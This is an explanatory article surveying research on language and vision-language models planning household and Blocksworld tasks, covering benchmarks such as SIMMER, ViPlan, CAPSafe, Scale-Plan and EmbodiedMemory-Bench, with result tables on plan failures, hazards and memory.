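| Failures per plan | Ordinary prompt | With state tracking | With safety checks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking reduced immediate failures by 61% and left latent ones unchanged. Safety checks halved latent failures and had little effect on immediate ones. With both, the share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%. In the bacon recipe, GPT-5.4 now handled the bread and cheese before touching the bacon, and it switched off the stove.

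However, the developers also changed the reasoning settings for two models, so some of the improvement may come from additional reasoning. GPT-5.4 went from low to high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6, whose error-free plans rose from 11% to 52%, gained extended thinking. The other four models kept their settings and improved less evenly. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1% to 26% error-free plans and Gemini 3 Flash from 17% to 24%, while Llama and Qwen made fewer mistakes but still produced almost no error-free plans. The prompt therefore helps by itself, but it is uncertain how much of GPT-5.4's gain came from it.

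Self-Refine, a simpler method, was used here with a review checklist that covers preconditions and hazards. It raised the share of error-free plans to 35% for GPT-5.4 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.6. It did about as well as the foresight prompt against latent failures. GPT-5.4 had 0.40 latent failures per plan with Self-Refine and 0.34 with the foresight prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.26 with Self-Refine and 0.30 with the foresight prompt. Checking every step did better than Self-Refine on immediate failures, where an early mistake can invalidate later steps.

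### Why other planning methods failed

LLM+P has a language model translate the task into PDDL and then calls a classical planner. With GPT-5.4 as the translator, the planner failed on all 100 recipes. The developers say the translations couldn't capture the unstated constraints. But missing preconditions make plans easier to find, as in *Embodied Agent Interface*, so the translations probably had some other fault.

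Even a translation that worked might have produced unsafe plans. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for household tasks, has a language model write the preconditions and effects as program code. Most of its rules were accurate, but they omitted that a robot with both hands full cannot handle another object and that nobody can open a running dishwasher.

Another method, RAP, uses the language model to simulate possible futures and searches through them, but it found only two or three valid steps per recipe. ProgPrompt, which has the model write its plan as a program, averaged 4.47 failures per plan, compared with 2.86 for the ordinary prompt. Its plans varied widely in quality, though, and 19% were error-free. Showing GPT-5.4 a few examples of latent failures helped more than any of these methods, raising the share of error-free plans to 32%.

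### What the models were told

SIMMER's ordinary prompt states the rules that models break in immediate failures, so the objection that it penalizes models for breaking unstated rules does not apply to those failures. The prompt lists every object with its state and location, and every action with its preconditions and effects. It also states that the robot can hold one object at a time and must open a container before taking something out. Models broke these rules in 66% to 99% of their plans.

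The objection has some merit for latent failures. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention contamination or washing hands, and doesn't tell the model to switch off appliances. The developers print nine of the action definitions, and none includes contamination as an effect. For instance, putting an object on a surface only changes the object's location and frees the robot's hands.

The prompts that reduced latent failures name these hazards. The foresight prompt gives the example of using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables without cleaning it. So some of the gain comes from telling the model what the audit checks for. The separate tests of the prompt's two parts are consistent with this, since latent failures fell only when the prompt included the safety checks.

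The ordinary prompt is fair if it omits only what a competent cook would know without being told. Most of SIMMER's hidden rules meet this standard. A competent cook would know to turn off the stove. According to *4 Steps to Food Safety*, the US government's advice for home cooks, people should wash boards, utensils and hands after they touch raw meat, keep a separate board for food that won't be cooked, and rinse fruit and vegetables.

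The rule for eggs is harder to defend. SIMMER's eggs start out dirty, and the developers expect the robot to wash them before cracking them. But the same government advice is not to wash eggs. *Washing Food*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), explains that producers have already washed shop eggs and that more handling at home could spread bacteria. For an egg that does need cleaning, USDA's *Egg-citing Facts About Handling Eggs* recommends a dry cloth. Dropping the egg rule would probably not change the overall findings, since contamination through contact was the most common latent failure.

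### Knowing a rule and using it

Telling a model the rules helps but doesn't solve the problem. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps on 243 household tasks, with an average of 12 potential hazards per scene. The simulator checks for hazards before each action and at the end, so it also catches hazards that later disappear. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without causing any hazard.

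| Model | No safety information | Written guidelines | Guidelines and examples | Guidelines, examples and a review of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8 | 67.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.1 | 18.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Guidelines nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score, so withholding them makes a test much harder. But the model already had knowledge of most of the rules. When Farag and colleagues showed it single actions and asked whether each was safe, it recognised 99% of the unsafe ones. That question prompts the model to consider safety, while an ordinary request for a plan does not. The model's remaining failures were mostly hazards left behind after the task, such as an open fridge or a running appliance.

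A model that plans almost perfectly can also produce dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 models on PDDL tasks that include the facts relevant to safety but not the rules about what is dangerous. For example, a robot has to put down a knife, and the state includes `child_near(table)`. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it near a child, so the safe choice is to put it in a drawer.

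The hidden rules are conditional effects on a danger counter d, which starts at 0. If action aᵢ has a danger condition c and an amount of danger δ, then

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if c holds just before the action, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still 0 at the end. On 1,044 tasks chosen for difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% but produced dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, and 81% of its valid plans were safe.

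Reasoning improved the validity of plans more than their safety. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reasoned before answering, its share of valid plans rose from about 52% to 99%, but its share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they were valid, rose only from 46% to 57%. If GPT-5.4 responds similarly, its higher reasoning effort in SIMMER may explain more of the drop in immediate failures than of the drop in latent ones.

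### Caution without understanding

A prompt full of warnings might just make a model more cautious. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk*, using pairs of everyday questions. The best-known example of an unstated precondition is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. But a model that always recommends driving would also get this right, so the test pairs each question with a version that lacks the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

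GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it didn't. People did so 96% and 10% of the time. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's score on unpaired questions by nine points made it no better at telling the paired versions apart. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found the same when they prompted ten models to list preconditions or consider alternatives, as SIMMER's foresight prompt does. The models mostly became more cautious whether or not the requirement applied.

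SIMMER has no paired recipes, but its rules partly guard against blanket caution. The robot can wash only dirty objects, so a plan that washed everything would cause immediate failures. GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell along with its latent ones, which suggests that it did not wash everything. Needless washing can also do harm in a real kitchen. USDA research found that rinsing raw poultry increases the risk of spreading bacteria.

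## Reading predicates from images

SIMMER's prompt gives the model the full state of the kitchen, but a robot has to get that state from its cameras. A vision-language model can help in two ways. As a planner, it looks at an image and chooses the actions itself. As a grounder, it only answers yes-no questions about single facts, such as whether the fridge is open, and a classical planner chooses the actions.

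Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare these two approaches, which they call VLM-as-planner and VLM-as-grounder. They released it in May 2025 and revised it in 2026. On average across five open models, VLM-as-grounder solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and VLM-as-planner solved 9%. But in household tasks, VLM-as-grounder solved 5% and VLM-as-planner solved 34%.

### From yes-no answers to a plan

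One of the Blocksworld tasks has three blocks and four columns. The purple block starts in column 1, the yellow in column 2 and the red in column 4. The goal is red in column 1, yellow in column 3 and purple in column 4. The only action moves a block to another column, and the block must have nothing on top of it. The shortest plan has four moves because purple and red have to swap places: yellow to column 3, purple to column 2, red to column 1, purple to column 4.

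VLM-as-grounder handles such a task as follows:

1. **List the starting facts.** A program fills in every predicate with object names and turns each result into a question. For example, clear(purple) becomes a question about whether the purple block is the topmost in its column. The VLM answers each question from the image.
2. **Plan.** The planner Fast Downward takes the answers as the starting state and looks for a plan.
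3. **Check the preconditions.** Before purple moves to column 2, the VLM answers from the current image whether purple is topmost and whether it is already in column 2.
4. **Act.** If the answers permit the move, the simulator tries to carry it out. An inapplicable action leaves the scene unchanged and counts as failed.
5. **Check the effects.** The VLM looks at the new image and answers whether purple is now in column 2.
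6. **Replan.** If an answer doesn't match what the planner expected, the planner starts again from the corrected state.

This small task has 45 possible facts, excluding any object's relation to itself. Of these, 24 concern whether one column is to the left or right of another. No action depends on these 24, but the VLM still has to judge whether each is true.

VLM-as-planner receives the image, the goal, the rules for each action in plain English, and a record of earlier actions that marks the failed ones. In one version the VLM writes a whole plan, and in the other it names only the next action. It can revise its choice after a failure, but the record doesn't include the reason.

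### Two domains and a reversal

Each domain has 75 tasks in three levels of difficulty.

| | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Coloured blocks in labelled columns | Rooms in the simulator iGibson |
| Predicates | on, in column, clear, left of, right of | reachable, holding, open, on top of, next to, inside |
| Actions | Move a block to a column | Walk to, grasp, place on, place next to, place inside, open, close |
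| Example | Rearrange six blocks in four columns | Sort groceries, put toys away, clean out drawers |
| Shortest plans | 3 to 15 actions | 4 to 15 actions |

A Blocksworld image shows every block, but in the household, furniture and closed containers hide many objects, so both approaches receive as text the facts about objects out of view. Without them, the agent would have to search the rooms first. When several objects of the same kind are in sight, the simulator draws labelled boxes around them so the VLM doesn't have to work out which drawer is which.

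The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the five models and over the versions of each approach.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, VLM-as-planner | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, VLM-as-grounder | 67 | 47 | 24 |
| Household, VLM-as-planner | 58 | 27 | 18 |
| Household, VLM-as-grounder | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The averages hide large differences between models. With the basic version of VLM-as-grounder, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the Blocksworld tasks and Gemma-3 27B solved 7%. The other three models were InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Merler and colleagues chose these five because they performed best among 21 open models on the same tasks, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

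The reversal also occurs with a closed model, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It solved 69% of the Blocksworld tasks as a grounder and 13% when it wrote the plans, but 5% of the household tasks as a grounder and 55% as a planner. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these figures don't show what current VLMs can do.

Each model attempted each task once, and each level has only 25 tasks, so differences of a few points between versions of the same approach mean little. But the gaps between the two approaches are far too large to be due to chance.

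### Planning with a blank image

VLM-as-planner's better results in the household could mean that VLMs understand rooms better than blocks. To test this, Merler and colleagues ran InternVL3.5 38B with every image replaced by a blank one and the text unchanged.

| Tasks solved, in percent | With images | With blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, VLM-as-planner | 16 | 4 |
| Household, VLM-as-planner | 24 | 24 |
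| Blocksworld, VLM-as-grounder | 83 | 0 |
| Household, VLM-as-grounder | 4 | 0 |

The model planned household tasks equally well without seeing anything. It still had the goal, the rules, the facts about hidden objects and the record of failed actions, and it knew from its training how people usually do chores. For example, one of the easy tasks is to lock every door, and a model can guess most of that plan from the words alone: walk to a door, close it and go on to the next. It can't use knowledge of common habits to work out which column holds the red block.

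The averages were equal, but with blank images the model solved more easy household tasks (16 instead of 11) and fewer hard ones (none instead of 5). The numbers are small, but they suggest that images matter more in longer tasks, where guessing is less likely to be enough. Only one model was tested this way, so it is unclear how much the others relied on the images.

The household result is therefore weak evidence that a VLM can plan from what it sees. The test explains why VLM-as-planner did much better in the household than in Blocksworld, but not why the grounder failed there.

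### Facts that are hard to see

In Blocksworld, the stronger models read most predicates almost perfectly. The exception was `clear`, on which some models did little better than guessing. To decide whether a block is clear, a VLM has to find the block and check that no other block is on top of it.

In the household setting, even the best models scored below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable". They did better on "holding" and "inside", which leave less room for interpretation. Even people might disagree about whether a cup half a metre from a plate is "next to" it, and a slightly open drawer can look closed from the front.

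An answer about the predicate "reachable" can also seem right in the image but contradict the household rules. Under these rules, walking to one object puts every other object out of reach, except the contents of an open container. If two books lie side by side, both look reachable, but only the one the agent walked to counts. VLM-as-planner's prompt includes this rule, but the grounder's prompt describes the scene in two sentences and doesn't define "reachable". Defining it might have raised the grounder's score without any improvement in the VLM's vision. A system that invents its own predicates could also favor ones it can read reliably.

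Without written reasoning, the five models answered between 46% and 80% of the household questions correctly, depending on the model and the level. Random guessing would give about 50%. Some of the lowest figures may reflect repetition, since a model that is stuck faces the same question repeatedly and each wrong answer counts.

A model can score high accuracy without reading the image well, because most possible facts are false. In the three-block task described above, 21 of the possible facts concern the blocks, and only six of them are true at the start. A model that always answered "no" would get 15 of the 21 right. DeepSeek-VL2, which tends to answer "no", answered 91% of the questions correctly on the easy Blocksworld tasks but solved none of the tasks. It was right only 23% of the time on the "clear" predicate.

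The grounder's prompt also requires a "yes" or "no" even when an object is partly hidden, so the VLM cannot answer that it is unable to tell, and the planner treats every answer as certain. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) instead proposes having the VLM estimate how uncertain each fact is and having the planner work with beliefs about the state rather than a single assumed state. If it is unclear whether the apple is in the fridge, such a planner can plan to open the door and check.

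VLM-as-grounder can work in homes despite partial observability. Albinhassan and colleagues' household system also successfully gets facts from images for a symbolic planner.

### A hundred and twenty answers

An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 120 are correct is p¹²⁰, the same formula as for a plan of 120 steps.

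| Accuracy per answer | Chance of 120 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

For a 90% chance of an episode without errors, the accuracy has to be

0.9^(1/120) ≈ 0.9991

or about 99.91%, which allows one wrong answer in roughly 1,140. A test that asks a VLM separate questions about separate images would rate 99% as excellent, yet a planner that depends on 120 such answers would start from or act on a false fact in most episodes.

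As with plans, the formula is only a rough guide. A VLM that mistakes one block for another will probably give several wrong answers about the same image. Errors therefore cluster, and more episodes have no errors than the formula predicts. Some errors are also harmless, such as a wrong answer about the order of the columns.

The kind of error a model makes matters a lot, even when overall accuracy is the same. The table gives the results of two equally accurate models on the hard Blocksworld tasks.

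| | InternVL3.5 38B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 98% | 98% |
| Correct on "on" | 95% | 98% |
| Correct on "clear" | 100% | 81% |
| Tasks solved | 60% | 8% |

The larger model misread `on` more often than the smaller one but solved more than seven times as many tasks, probably because it never misread `clear`, which is a precondition of every move. The smaller model's 98% score obscures its weakness on `clear` because it includes many easy questions about the order of the columns, all of which the model answered correctly.

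Merler and colleagues point out that `clear` follows from `on`, so a program could work it out instead of asking the model. With six blocks, working out whether one block is clear takes five correct answers about `on`. The smaller model answers 98% of `on` questions correctly, so if errors were independent, it would get all five right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% when asked about `clear` directly. The larger model answers 95% of `on` questions correctly, so under the same assumption it would get all five right only 77% of the time, which is worse than when asked directly.

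### Wrongly denied and wrongly confirmed

A VLM can misjudge a precondition in two ways, and the consequences differ.

First, the VLM may classify a precondition as false when it is true. In one Blocksworld episode, an orange block was clear, meaning it was on top of its column, but the VLM classified it as not clear. Under the rules, a covered block becomes clear only when the block on top of it is moved. If the VLM also correctly detects that no block is on the orange one, the planner has no block to remove, so it finds no plan and the episode ends, even though the move was possible. Because the system never tries the move, the simulator cannot expose the error.

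The VLM can confirm a precondition that doesn't hold. In one household episode, it classified an open window as closed because it detected no gap between the panes. The planner selected the action of opening the window, and the simulator rejected it. The rejection was evidence that one of the VLM's answers was wrong, but it changed nothing in the room. The VLM therefore gave the same answer about the same scene, and the planner could repeat the attempt indefinitely.

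Merler and colleagues tried to break such loops by listing the VLM's earlier answers about the same image in the prompt. After a rejected action, the prompt also included a warning that one or more of these answers were very likely wrong. This memory hardly changed the results, which stayed at 47% in Blocksworld and rose from 4% to 5% in the household. The warning doesn't identify which answers to change, and the VLM has no new view of the scene. A robot that moved its camera before answering again would at least have new evidence, though ViPlan doesn't test this.

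Checking works when the VLM reads the scene accurately. In an early version of the Blocksworld test, each action had a 10% chance of failing at random. InternVL3.5 38B solved 100%, 88% and 68% of the easy, medium and hard tasks, compared with 100%, 88% and 60% without random failures. After a failed move, the block is still in its old column, so an accurate answer reveals the failure. The rise on the hard tasks is probably due to chance, since random failures shouldn't make a task easier.

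VLM-as-planner also gets stuck. In one Blocksworld episode, a model kept alternating between two impossible moves: putting a green block in the column it was already in, and moving a yellow block that wasn't free. In other episodes, a model repeated the same failed action or returned output that the program couldn't read.

### Does written reasoning help?

Merler and colleagues also ran each version with chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the five-model averages, in percent.

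| | Blocksworld, without | Blocksworld, with | Household, without | Household, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a whole plan | 7 | 10 | 39 | 23 |
| Choose the next action | 7 | 14 | 41 | 35 |
| Answer yes-no questions | 47 | 44 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer questions with memory | 47 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

Reasoning brought no consistent gain and clearly lowered success when the VLM had to write whole household plans. One cause was the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Qwen3-VL 32B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit, and in one Blocksworld episode a model repeated the same paragraph 24 times without naming an action. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased Qwen3-VL 32B's success on household plans from 20% to 35%. This raised the five-model average only from 23% to 26%, still well below the 39% without reasoning.

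For some models, however, reasoning made a large difference in Blocksworld. GPT-4.1, which isn't part of the average, solved 11% of the tasks when it wrote plans directly and 48% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 1% to 24%, while InternVL3.5 38B fell from 16% to 4%. The flat average thus combines gains and losses, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for planning from images. It is also poor evidence about newer models that reason at length, because the tested models reasoned only briefly.

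Yes-no questions give a VLM less to reason about. A VLM that misperceives the gap in a window can describe the scene incorrectly in detail and still answer wrongly, as happened in the household episode above.

### Writing the whole task file

A VLM can write the entire PDDL task file (the objects, the starting state and the goal) instead of answering one question at a time. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, a study from September 2025, calls this VLM-as-formalizer. The VLM receives one or more images, a written instruction, the domain file and an example from another domain. Fast Downward then looks for a plan, and a simulator checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

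The VLM has more to do here than in ViPlan, because nobody gives it a list of objects. It has to detect every block or cup, name it and use that name consistently. But it describes the scene only once and doesn't have to check it again after each action.

The study compares five ways of writing the file with a sixth method in which the VLM writes the plan itself.

| Method | What the VLM does |
|---|---|
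| Direct plan | Writes the actions without a task file or a planner |
| Direct file | Writes the task file straight from the images |
| Caption | Describes the scene in words, then writes the file |
| Scene graph | Lists the objects and their relations, then writes the file |
| Scene graph, relations checked together | Also judges the possible relations, all in one call |
| Scene graph, relations checked separately | Also judges the possible relations, each in its own call |

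The researchers used an existing set of simulated Blocksworld images and created two new datasets. Blocksworld-Real has real images of blocks, some of poor quality, taken from several angles, and ALFRED-Multi shows household scenes from several viewpoints. A single image in these new datasets may not show everything, so the VLM must recognise the same object in different views.

The current version of the study tests GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. With both models and on all three datasets, every method that used a planner solved more tasks than the direct plan. Every task file was free of syntax errors, but the files still failed often because a file can follow PDDL's grammar and describe the wrong scene.

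### The facts that go missing

The researchers looked for errors by comparing each file's objects, starting facts and goal facts with the correct ones. The VLMs left out correct items more often than they added false ones. With one method, 89% of the starting facts that GPT-5.2 listed were correct, but it listed only 80% of those it should have. Qwen3-VL-235B did far worse with some methods, listing only 6% of the true starting facts with one of them.

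Omissions are particularly damaging in PDDL because the planner treats every unlisted fact as false, whereas a person reading the file would probably guess what is missing. If a red block stands on the table with nothing on top of it, the file needs both ontable(red) and clear(red), but VLMs often write only one of them. Picking up the block requires both, so the planner cannot use that action on it. If the goal requires moving the block, there is no plan.

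The researchers conclude that relations between objects are the main bottleneck for weaker VLMs. Qwen3-VL-235B was markedly worse at starting facts, which it had to read from the image, than at naming objects or at goal facts, which came from the instruction. GPT-5.2 did at least as well on starting facts as on goal facts, and the researchers judge that stronger models have largely overcome the problem. Even GPT-5.2, however, left out a fifth of the starting facts with the method mentioned above. Many omissions are harmless because they concern objects the plan doesn't involve.

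Captioning the scene first raised the weaker model's success by up to 24 percentage points over writing the file directly, but GPT-5.2 did about as well or better without any intermediate step. The more elaborate checks of relations gave neither model an advantage.

The form of the description also affected which facts the VLM missed. In one Blocksworld-Real scene, the caption method described a stack of blue, orange and purple blocks correctly but got a stack of red and yellow blocks wrong. The scene-graph method found every block that stood on the table but missed many facts about which block was on which and which blocks were clear. The caption prompt directed the VLM's attention to whole stacks and the scene-graph prompt to one predicate at a time, so combining the two descriptions might recover facts that either misses alone.

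### Why the two household results differ

Using a planner worked much worse than letting the VLM choose the actions in ViPlan's household domain, but better on ALFRED-Multi. The studies use different tasks, predicates and models, so no single cause is certain, though two differences in design probably matter.

The two studies differ in what happens after a mistake. ViPlan's VLM-as-planner is told which actions failed and can try others, which suits household chores that can be done in many ways. In the formalisation study, the direct method writes a complete plan, and one bad action can ruin it. The studies also differ in how often the VLM has to read the scene. ViPlan's grounder rereads facts before and after every action, from whatever viewpoint the robot has reached, and a wrong answer at any point can stop a good plan. The formaliser sees several views at the start, and the planner then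 computes the effects of each action without using the images again.

That advantage would shrink if actions could fail. In ViPlan, a VLM that reads the scene accurately can detect that a block never moved, but a system that relies on its original file would continue as if it had.

Both the formalisation study and ViPlan, in its main experiments, also limited each VLM answer to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The formalisation study suggests that direct planning did so badly because the VLMs could not reason at length. Language models became much better at planning from PDDL descriptions once they could do so. The weak results for direct planning from images therefore apply to VLMs that answered briefly, and a fair test of current models would let them reason for as long as text-only planners do.

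## Finding and remembering the relevant objects

In ViPlan's household tasks, the agent received the facts about objects it couldn't see. A robot in a real home would have to find those objects itself and keep track of where they are. It would also have to choose which objects belong in the plan. Agia, Jatavallabhula and colleagues point out in *TASKOGRAPHY* that maps of even small environments contain hundreds of objects, too many for practical planning. In a home with 1,269 objects, a single relation between two objects, such as "next to", has about 1.6 million possible facts.

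### Homes as scene graphs

A scene graph is a map made of nodes and links. In the definition that Sakçak and Verdoja (2026) give in *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning*, the nodes are the building, its rooms, places within the rooms, the objects and the robot. The links are relations of three kinds:

- Inclusion: the kitchen contains the place by the window.
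- Adjacency: the robot can move directly from one place to another.
- Carrying: the table carries the mug, so the mug moves if the table moves.

Actions change the links the same way they change facts in PDDL. When the robot picks up the mug, a link from the robot to the mug replaces the link from the table to the mug.

In *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023), a language model searches such a graph for the part it needs. It starts with a collapsed version that hides the contents of each room, then opens rooms that seem relevant and closes those that turn out not to be. It writes a plan from what remains and corrects any errors reported by a simulator of the graph.

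In October 2026, Nam, Cho and colleagues published a new test of this approach in *OntoPlan*. They ran their own version of SayPlan with GPT-4o on 150 tasks in buildings with 50 to 1,269 objects, and it completed 27% of the tasks. Their own system, also with GPT-4o, completed 89% and used about a twelfth as many tokens. It keeps the graph in a database that the model can query, but it also uses a classical planner to write the plan, so better selection of objects explains only part of the gap. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might search the graph more successfully.

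Nam and colleagues give the planner the objects named in each subgoal, along with the containers, surfaces and contents linked to them. A tool in another room would be missing from this set unless it appeared in a subgoal.

### Working backwards from the goal to the tools

*Scale-Plan*, which Gupta, Bae and colleagues (2026) posted in March, looks for such tools in the action model. It doesn't search a scene graph. It builds an action graph, in which the nodes are actions and a link from action a to action b means that a helps to make b possible. If pre(b) is the set of b's preconditions and eff(a) the set of a's effects, the program adds links by two rules:

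- Strict: add a link if pre(b) ⊆ eff(a), so that a supplies everything b needs.
- Relaxed: add a link if pre(b) and eff(a) share at least one fact, provided that b has no incoming strict link or a has no outgoing one.

The earlier kitchen example shows why the second rule is necessary. To put the apple in the microwave, the robot must be holding the apple and the microwave must be open. Taking the apple and opening the microwave each satisfy only one of these conditions, so neither action has a strict link to put-in, but the relaxed rule links both to it.

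The selection and planning then go as follows:

1. A program builds the action graph from the PDDL domain file, once for all tasks.
2. The language model reads the instruction and proposes a few actions, with their objects, that would fulfil it.
3. The program follows the links backwards from these actions and collects the earlier actions that could supply their preconditions.
4. It keeps the objects that appear in the collected actions and drops the rest.
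5. The language model splits the task into subtasks, divides them among the robots and writes the plan.

Take the instruction "put sliced tomato on the plate", which extends an example by Gupta and colleagues.

| Action, working backwards | What it requires | Objects kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| place(tomato, plate) | sliced(tomato) | tomato, plate |
| slice(tomato) | holding(knife) | tomato, plate |
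| pick-up(knife) | a knife within reach | tomato, plate, knife |

The instruction doesn't mention a knife, so a filter that kept only the objects in the instruction would drop it. The backward search finds the knife because slicing has holding(knife) as a precondition, but the rules don't specify which knife to use or which drawer it is in.

### How much the selection helped

Gupta and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 49 tasks for teams of simulated robots. They first had to repair the tasks, which came from an earlier benchmark. For example, the old version of "wash the fork and put it in the bowl, and turn off the light" checked only whether the fork was in the bowl. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

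| Method | Simple (25 tasks) | Complex (17) | Vague (7) | All (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 writes the plan directly | 44 | 18 | 57 | 37 |
| LaMMA-P, the best earlier system tested | 76 | 24 | 43 | 53 |
| Scale-Plan without selection | 80 | 44 | 71 | 66 |
| Scale-Plan, language model selects alone | 88 | 41 | 57 | 67 |
| Scale-Plan, complete | 92 | 59 | 71 | 78 |

Scale-Plan beats LaMMA-P by 25 points, and about half of that lead remains when the selection step is switched off. Selection adds 12 points, or about six tasks. The action graph's advantage over a language model selecting alone is five tasks, three of them complex. These differences are small, though one would expect a gain on complex tasks.

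Selection did not make individual actions more reliable. About 94% of them worked in the simulator with or without it. The search can identify the objects a task needs, but no planner or checker examines the final plan, so the language model can still write a plan that violates a precondition. In one task, a robot tried to put a plunger in a closed cabinet. In another, it tried to pick up sliced lettuce while still holding the knife.

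### When a needed object is missing

The effect of leaving an object off the list depends on whether a classical planner or a language model writes the plan. If the knife is missing from the list, a classical planner treats it as nonexistent and finds no way to slice the tomato. A language model may omit the slicing step or use a knife anyway.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their system can drop relevant objects when an instruction is vague. The backward search cannot recover them, because it starts from the actions that the language model proposes. For example, one vague task is to prepare ingredients for a sandwich tomorrow. If the model proposes no action involving bread, the search won't find bread through the preconditions of the other actions.

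Common sense can identify relevant objects that don't appear in any precondition. In an example from *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth* (2026), the task is to pack a pair of eyeglasses for travel, and the reduced graph keeps a glasses case and a backpack. Distance is a less reliable guide to relevance. *LENS* (2026) shows a cluttered scene in which an object blocks the robot's approach to the target but isn't among the objects nearest the target. A planner that considered only the nearest objects would not plan to move the blocking one.

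Sakçak and Verdoja state exactly when a reduced graph is good enough. Let κ(G) be the reduced version of a full graph G, and f(G, u) the full graph after action u. Two conditions must hold:

- If κ(G) = κ(H), then κ(f(G, u)) = κ(f(H, u)) for every action u. Two situations that look the same in the reduced graph must still look the same after any action.
- The reduced record of a run always shows whether the run fulfilled the task.

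The paper proves that any plan found on such a graph also works on the full one. In its example, a robot has to bring a mug to a desk without passing through place p₄. If the graph leaves out the desk, it can't show whether the mug has arrived. If it merges all places into one, it can't show whether the robot is close enough to pick up the mug. If it merges only p₄ with its neighbours, it can't show whether the robot went through p₄. The remaining places can be merged safely as long as p₄, the mug's place and the desk's place stay separate.

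The theorem can show that a reduction is bad, but it doesn't produce a good one. It also assumes the full graph is correct, and a graph of an occupied home soon goes out of date.

### Turning a history into memory and action

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of such changes. It has 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. In each one, the agent receives a history of earlier observations, actions and results, then a new task to complete in at most eight actions. The history contains a decisive piece of evidence, typically followed by about 50 steps of unrelated activity.

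The episodes cover four kinds of memory. The last column gives the share of failures that Liang and colleagues attributed to each kind in an earlier test.

| What the agent must remember | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual details | A laptop was among several things on the coffee table. Later, the agent has to find it. | 35% |
| Changes in the home | A book moved from the bed to a box and then to the desk. The agent has to look on the desk. | 18% |
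| What the result of an action revealed | The top drawer turned out to be locked. The agent has to use the bottom one. | 31% |
| Lessons from experience | Someone corrected the agent by having a knife and a spoon put in a drawer. The agent has to put a fork there too. | 7% |

Liang and colleagues also built Embodied-Memorizer, a memory system for language models. The model goes through the history one step at a time, before it knows the task, and writes to three stores. Spatial memory holds the latest known location and state of each object. Event memory lists every action with its result and can summarise several corrections as a rule. Scene memory keeps selected images with captions, labelled by room. Once it has the task, the model queries these stores, writes a sequence of actions and carries it out. If an action fails, the model records the result, queries the memory again and makes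 a new plan.

When the model records a new relation r for an object v, spatial memory changes the object's set of relations R(v) to

(R(v) \ F(r)) ∪ {r}

where F(r) contains the old relations that conflict with r. If the book is now on the desk, "on the bed" has to go. This has the same form as the rule for applying an action in PDDL, with an observation in place of the action.

The benchmark's main results come from models without this system. These models received the whole history as text and only the current view as an image. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the average weights the four kinds equally.

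| Model | Average | Visual details | Changes | Results of actions | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.9 | 47.1 | 20.3 | 45.3 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.3 | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 |
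| GPT-5.4-mini with Embodied-Memorizer | 58.9 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 |

The other open general-purpose models scored between 15.5% and 40.9%. Models built for robots ranged from 0.8% for Cambrian-S-7B to 52.4% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was tested on only a tenth of the episodes. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

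For the strongest models, the hardest episodes were those in which the home had changed. GPT-5.4-mini went to an outdated or otherwise wrong place in 64% of these episodes, although the history contained the new location. The memory system more than doubled its score on them. This fits the purpose of spatial memory, since the model no longer has to work out which recorded location is the latest.

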